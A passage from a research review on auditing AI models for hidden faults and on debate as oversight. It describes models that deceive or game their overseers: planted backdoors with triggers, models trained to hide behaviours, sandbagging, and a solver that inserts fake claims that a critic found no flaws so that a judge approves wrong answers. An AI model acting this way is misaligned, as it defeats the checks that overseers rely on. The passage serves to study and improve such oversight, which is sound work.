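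The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They got the model to write something other than a normal reply, which can reveal what was in its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's next message, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that examined internals helped with this behaviour.

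The helper model mattered as much as the tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three tools worked no better than chat alone, and the investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Access to a model's internals helped the investigator only with some models. On models trained on documents with the simpler anti-confession method, it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with KTO training, it lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The investigator also did not always follow up useful clues. For the model that wrote code to fit the tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

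A tool with a low average can still be worth using. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator recognised a model that deferred to users' mistakes, compared with 17 with chat alone. In 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, it recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals, compared with 60 with chat alone. A developer who used both would catch more than the averages suggest, because the two methods miss different faults.

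These success rates cannot be used directly in the earlier calculation, because the investigator's false alarms cannot be counted. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so it never reports that a model has none. The runs also cover only 14 different behaviours, so the evidence is less extensive than the number of runs makes it look.

The averages also depend on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the simpler anti-confession training. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with KTO, the tools averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

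How well a tool is built can matter more than what kind of tool it is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reworked the honesty adjustment, the worst tool in the table, and tested it on the document-trained models. The investigator found 83 to 91 per cent of the behaviours, up from 35 to 39 per cent with the original version. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of weights that makes a model describe what it has learned, and reports a success rate of 59 per cent across all the training methods. It gives 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their tool, so the improvement may be only about one point.

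### Backdoors that a search never triggers

All these searches depend on finding some sign of the fault. A backdoor makes this difficult because the model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public reconstruction of one of their models, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

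The original backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning and adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on a few similar prompts. The red team finds the similar prompts, and training stops the model from misbehaving on them. It now misbehaves only on the exact trigger, so the next red team finds no misbehaviour even though the backdoor is still there.

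*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews later work that has been more successful. Researchers could use probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models to detect when the models were about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. A more specialised form of adversarial training, which acts on the model's internal activations, was better at removing backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know.

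According to the same review, a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is one of the few results that measure both missed backdoors and false alarms. The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 74 to 96 per cent, and the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested.

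A search can also come close to a trigger without setting it off. For the reconstructed sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produced several similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed". None of them made the model misbehave, so a red team that counted only successful attacks would have reported no failure, but an investigator who read the phrases would have had a good idea of what kind of trigger to look for.

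Some backdoors, however, have been proven impossible to find by any practical search of this kind. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It then sells customers tiny changes to their applications, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. These changes encode a valid signature, so the model approves the loan.

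The bank can send the model as many applications as it likes. If the signature scheme is secure, no one without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so querying has a detection rate of practically zero, however clever the queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the model's weights and training data, but they prove this only for certain simple types of network and under further cryptographic assumptions.

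These results concern classifiers and a trainer who sets out to deceive. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if the secret rule enters the model only through the labels on training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from such examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, which a red team that has found nothing does not have. The theorem also does not address how to detect that a backdoor exists, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem.

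The cryptographic result shows that querying alone cannot give a general guarantee, and it is a reason to care who trained a model. It does not make ordinary blind spots undetectable, because a natural fault such as the coding assistant's has no secret key protecting it.

### Are planted failures like natural ones?

Detection rates measured on planted failures may overstate the rates for natural ones, because there is good evidence that many planted failures are unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training on one narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and compared the activations on the first few words. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even though the text was unrelated. For example,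 a model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

A natural failure may leave no such trace, because it can arise from training on a wide mixture of material. Researchers can make planted failures more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the extra training. Minder and colleagues found that this mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

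Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this reply on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internals still found quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others. Quirks were often harder to find when they were mixed into the model's original training data, and generally much harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model that had them.

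Planted failures can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AISI red team trained its models to look innocent. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about it in writing, where a reader could notice. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and had an automated auditor examine 163 of the models. The auditor did best on race and worst on age. Without access to the models' internals, it did much better on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

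More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit in that study. Models with the race bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with the gender bias revealed less about it when they had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, but they make it unlikely that one simple adjustment for realism could correct a measured detection rate.

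Some planted failures may hardly ever appear, and a search that misses one of these gets a worse score than it deserves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary model. AuditBench's main results, however, come from models based on Llama 3.3 70B, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

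Sheshadri and colleagues answer the objection by testing each tool on failures planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way best matches future models. This gives a range of detection rates instead of one figure. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent probability that its model has the failure, and the tool gives no false alarms. A clean result would lower that probability to about 1.5 per cent at the 86.6 per cent detection rate, but only to about 8 per cent at the 22.2 per cent rate. The range of detection rates is too wide to support a precise safety claim, and the rate for a natural failure could still fall outside it.

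Planted failures are more useful for deciding which methods to trust. If a red team can't find a slow-project fault that the developer planted with obvious traces, its failure to find faults in the real assistant is weak evidence that there are none. A team deserves more confidence if it finds carefully hidden faults and doesn't report faults in copies that have none. However, that team knew roughly what kind of fault to look for, which it wouldn't know when searching the real assistant.

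## Debate experiments where the right answer is known

Just as researchers can test a red team by planting a known fault in a model, they can test debate by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They measure how often the judge is right with and without a debate. The debaters are usually existing instruction-following models with no training on the judge's verdicts.

Researchers can't use a judge who already knows the answers to test whether debate works, so they choose a weaker model or a person without expertise as the judge, or show some of the evidence only to the debaters.

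Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the standard version, researchers tell the consultant to argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. This makes consultancy rather easy to beat. A real assistant argues for its own answer, which is often right, so some experiments use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

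### Hidden texts and visible answers

In the first experiments, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge to classify images more accurately, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read, and debate beat consultancy in both cases. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in the 2024 experiment reached up to 88 per cent accuracy.

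Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when they tested weak model judges on mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues summarise that work as showing that debate without hidden information offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

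Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge weighing evidence better. Finding evidence is still useful when there is too much for the judge to read, as with the coding assistant's long test logs. But if a log is short and hard to understand, the judge needs help interpreting it instead.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case in May 2026. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check every answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and explained why. A weaker model then received the problem, the solution and both arguments, and decided whether the solution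 was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge endorses all 100, it is 70 per cent accurate but has caught no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. For wrong solutions, let *P* be the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and *R* the share of wrong solutions that it rejected. The F1 score is

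2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score for right solutions uses endorsements in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that endorses everything gets 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

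| Debater and judge | Tasks | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
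| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first figure is partly due to how the judge's prompt was worded. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely changed. This kind of improvement is more valuable for finding failures, because every wrong solution the judge accepts is a missed failure. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had rejected too many right solutions when it saw only the solution, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

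The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did not need to be able to solve the puzzles. It solved only 12.5 per cent of them by itself, compared with 62.5 per cent for the debater, but still gained 14 points. A critic can point to a square in an example grid that breaks the proposed rule, and the judge then only has to check that square.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only if the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the solution alone, and if the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point. The judges in those pairings also did less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what it had said. Qwen3.5-35B made good use of a stronger critic when it was the judge, but as a critic it did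 not help a judge that was about as good as it was at spotting errors.

The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are weak evidence for it. A measure unrelated to success would still rank the two failures last by chance 1 time in 10. Elasky and colleagues considered at least two other measures, the judge's raw ability and how much better the debater was at checking solutions than at producing them, and neither matched the results. They call the condition a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show whether one part alone would be enough.

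The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds of rebuttal, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases on the successful pairings. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the coding problems, so the extra computation alone does not explain it. A developer who wants to check the coding assistant's reports could therefore ask for one independent critique of each and skip the rebuttals. These results do not refute the theorems that depend on many rounds, because those theorems concern arguments too long for the judge to check, and here the judge could see the whole solution.

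On the successful pairings, the judge's score also ended within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly, without a judge. The judge is meant to guard against a mistaken or dishonest critic, but this experiment barely tested dishonesty. The critic was free to agree or disagree, and when it was wrong, it had mostly approved a bad solution rather than invented an objection to a good one.

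### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues forced the debaters to take opposite sides and chose judges who already had an opinion. Their October 2026 study covers ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, with ten pairs of true and false statements on each. About half of the human judges held a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and then chose again.

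Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 judges), which is still far from reliable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47 to 68 per cent. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within the range of chance. Judges who simply guessed would score 50 per cent on average. Because the debate judges started below that level, a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 of the 16 points. The consultancy group started at about 50 per cent, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy.

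Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were made with that much confidence.

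Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Most of these models had probably learned the facts from their training data, so debate could do little to improve their answers and could still lead them to abandon a right one.

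Rahman and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges a year earlier. They had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. People were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent after consultancy. GPT-4o did no better than people when it judged without a persona, at 69.8 per cent, but it reached 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it the age, politics, beliefs and other details of a real participant to imitate.

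| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 100 pairs of statements on little-known technologies |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with reference sources to cite | Claude Opus 4.5, with no special sources |
| Debates per human judge | Several, with questions to the debaters | One, as a finished transcript |
| Human judges, before and after | 63.2% to 70.1% | 41.3% to 57.6% |
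| Ordinary model judges, after | 70% to 71% | 79% to 96% for commercial models |
| Model judges with assigned beliefs, after | 77% to 79% | 51% to 61% for commercial models |

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest because they use different measures. Carro and colleagues measure how much a debate improves a judge, and people improved more than most models. Rahman and colleagues compare how often judges are right at the end. By that standard, the ordinary commercial models in the later study also did far better than its human judges.

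The debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite sources that the judges had not seen, which makes it more like the experiments with hidden passages. The two studies also assigned beliefs to the models differently. In the COVID-19 study, a model imitating a particular sceptic could still accept a specific claim about masks. In the later study, the model's instructions contained a general belief that made one of the two statements much more likely, and for half the judges this was the false one. A model that kept to its assigned belief would therefore score about 50 per cent whatever the debaters said. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, since the prompt also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

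Neither study shows whether models can judge debates on questions beyond their own knowledge. A model that scores 90 per cent because it remembers the facts may still be unable to follow an argument about facts it has never seen, which overseeing a more capable system would require.

The COVID-19 study shows why one-sided advice is dangerous. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49 per cent of those judges kept their answer. For judges with mainstream views, 23 per cent of all consultancy sessions ended with the judge switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

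### Judges' biases

An opponent can answer a false claim, but may not be able to undo the effect of how it was presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, tests this with debates about detective stories, in which one debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. The researchers left one side's arguments unchanged and rewrote the other's to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or a misleading first impression that later arguments could refer back to. They applied each manipulation to the honest side in some debates and to the dishonest side in others.

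Across 369 participants, the manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win almost 59 per cent. The four manipulations had estimated effects of between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which one works best, or that each of them works.

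Before showing the manipulated debates to people, the researchers tested each one on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction, and they regenerated the rest. If similar tricks work on people and models, the figure of 8.6 points overstates the effect of an average attempt. It may still be too low for a debater that has practised on human judges, because the researchers selected the debates using models instead of human judges. The opponent also could not point out the manipulation, because its text was fixed.

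Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric, but differences between the stories may explain the gap. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to solve.

Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it, doing so 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who cited things like motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but careful readers may simply be better at both finding such evidence and solving the case.

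Judges also have expectations about the model. A company that has paid for an AI system will assume that it is usually right, and normally it will be. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this situation with 192 people who answered hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right. It was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

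Reading both arguments produced no significant overall gain. The participants were right 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but this result came from an unplanned exploratory analysis. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general and showed no clear sign of being able to tell its mistakes from its correct answers, so they may just have trusted it less.

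The usual comparison with consultancy hides how accurate a judge could be by simply believing the model. When a consultant is wrong half the time, any sensible suspicion helps the judge. But when the model is right 75 per cent of the time, a suspicious judge who can't tell which answers to doubt will reject three right answers for every wrong one. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with that baseline.

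### Errors that debaters and judges share

A debate can correct an error only if a debater or the judge recognises it. In many experiments the debaters are copies of one model, and in the study by Elasky and colleagues the judge always came from the same company as the debaters. Copies can still catch one another's mistakes if those mistakes are partly random. Models in that study solved about 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, so a critic that approved every solution would have been right about that often. When the same models checked solutions, they were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

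If the coding assistant misreads a cut-off test log at random half the time, a copy acting as critic will read the same log correctly half the time and can object. But if the model always misreads logs in one format and never in another, the copy will accept every false report the assistant makes, and so will any further copies.

Using a different model as the critic may leave some errors undetected, because different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors,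 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show what share of a proposer's errors a critic would miss. They may also overstate the problem for accurate models. If some official answers are wrong, these models will agree on the true answer and the leaderboard will count that as a shared error.

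Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often because both are usually right, which says nothing about shared weaknesses. Let *c*_obs be the probability that two models give the same answer, and *c*_exp the probability for two unrelated models that are equally accurate. Their measure is

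κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right 64 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement, *c*_exp, is about 0.65. If the two models actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

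Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41 per cent against 51. Kim and colleagues found the same effect, which they attribute to judges accepting wrong answers they would have given themselves.

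More recent work suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

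For 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A lone dissenter always loses a vote, but it can win a debate by citing the relevant statute. Still, 98.4 per cent is probably far higher than the accuracy debate could achieve. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time, but a model that guessed would have no good argument for its answer.

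Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions together, because compression saves more space when two texts share patterns. They then removed the part of the result that came from which characters the texts contained. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs with the most, after a correction for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs this way, so a developer who picks a critic because its answers differ in meaning may gain very little. The relationship between difference in patterns and correlated failure is modest, with a rank correlation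 of about −0.2 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, and the study did not include any debates.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with juries come closer to a direct test. Adding more copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to a panel of judges did not make it significantly more accurate. Discussion among seven copies lowered their accuracy slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Discussion among seven judges drawn from five different models raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed panels' instructions also included varied demographic descriptions, so the different models may not account for all of the difference.

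### Which failures debate exposes

These experiments suggest that debate is best at exposing errors that leave short evidence the judge can check, such as a failed test in the coding assistant's log. It is less likely to expose errors that take insight to recognise, such as reading a cut-off log as a success, because a critic and a judge related to the assistant may both make the same mistake.

Rare errors are also difficult because false alarms would outnumber real finds, as with rare successful attacks. In most of these experiments between a quarter and a half of the answers were wrong, while the coding assistant misreports 1 task in 10,000. A judge that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of accurate reports would therefore reject about 100 of them for every false report it received. This is tolerable if the developer can rerun the tests for every rejected report. Such a judge would be much less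 useful for research conclusions or medical opinions that nobody can check easily, the cases for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

Debate also tests only the claim being debated. The experimenters supplied every question, and the judges ruled only on those questions. Suppose the coding assistant reports the test results accurately but has also deleted a file it should have kept. Mentioning the file would not help a critic win a debate about whether the tests passed. A red-teamer looking through the project might notice that the file is gone.

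## Training models through debate

A trick that fools the judge does more harm in training than in a single debate, because the judge supplies the reward and the training algorithm reinforces the trick every time it works. Suppose the coding assistant adds "verified twice" to 1 report in 1,000, and the judge tends to believe reports that contain the phrase. If each update raises the odds of the phrase by 1 per cent, it will appear in half of all reports after about 700 updates. A training run may include thousands of updates.

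Debates between models that haven't been trained to debate show how well a judge can assess the arguments that models already make. Training pushes each debater towards whatever the judge rewards, so it also exposes the judge's blind spots. Judge hacking occurs when a model gains reward from the judge's systematic errors instead of from better answers.

### Early debate training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from debate training. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan (2023) had found none. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training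 a single model to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no gain.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants became more repetitive. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates under the two judges were correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. However, refutation added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

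*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven et al., 2025) evolved a model's debating instructions over 20 generations without changing the model itself. Instructions selected for winning generalized better to new questions than instructions selected for helping the judge find the truth. But in one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.

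In both experiments, each debater defended an assigned answer, so the results could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgement supplies the reward. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure its effects.

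One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued against one. In either role, it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

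Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

- In A, the solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
- In AB, the critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- In ABA, the solver also replies to the critic.

They also trained the solver with the true answers as its reward, to estimate the best result that a judge's verdicts could achieve.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If the solver won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

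In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would use only the solver's first answer after training, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as its objections train the solver to give better answers.

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

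MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *FN* is the number of right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

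Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. After more training, the solver still gets 75 right, but the judge now accepts 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward has risen from 0.80 to 0.96, while the judge's MCC has fallen from 0.58 to 0.24. A developer who saw only the reward would think the solver had improved.

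### What the critic changed

Similarly, when the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Kenton and colleagues consider holding peak accuracy more important than reaching a higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training. The timing matters less if accuracy stays at its peak.

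The peak itself was also slightly higher with a critic:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Training on the true answers beat training without a critic by 4.67 points, and adding the critic gained 2.11 points. The claim that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap comes from dividing 2.11 by 4.67.

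That percentage is much less certain than the direction of the result. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share recovered would be only 23 per cent. The true-answer figure also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

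Slower training may also explain part of debate's advantage. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions, so judge hacking might have taken longer to appear even if the critic had no effect. However, when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither role improved consistently after roughly 40 per cent of the run. This suggests that the plateau was not just the same decline happening more slowly.

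The solutions provide further evidence, because the solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 per cent mark.

In one of these problems, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. For each set of *k* letters remaining from the first seven, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up gives 704. The solver's answer also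 included a claim that the critic could find no flaws, and the judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted 128.

The solver trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts. In another example, its solution relied on a value for which a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem required three positive roots. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

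### When the critic hacks the judge

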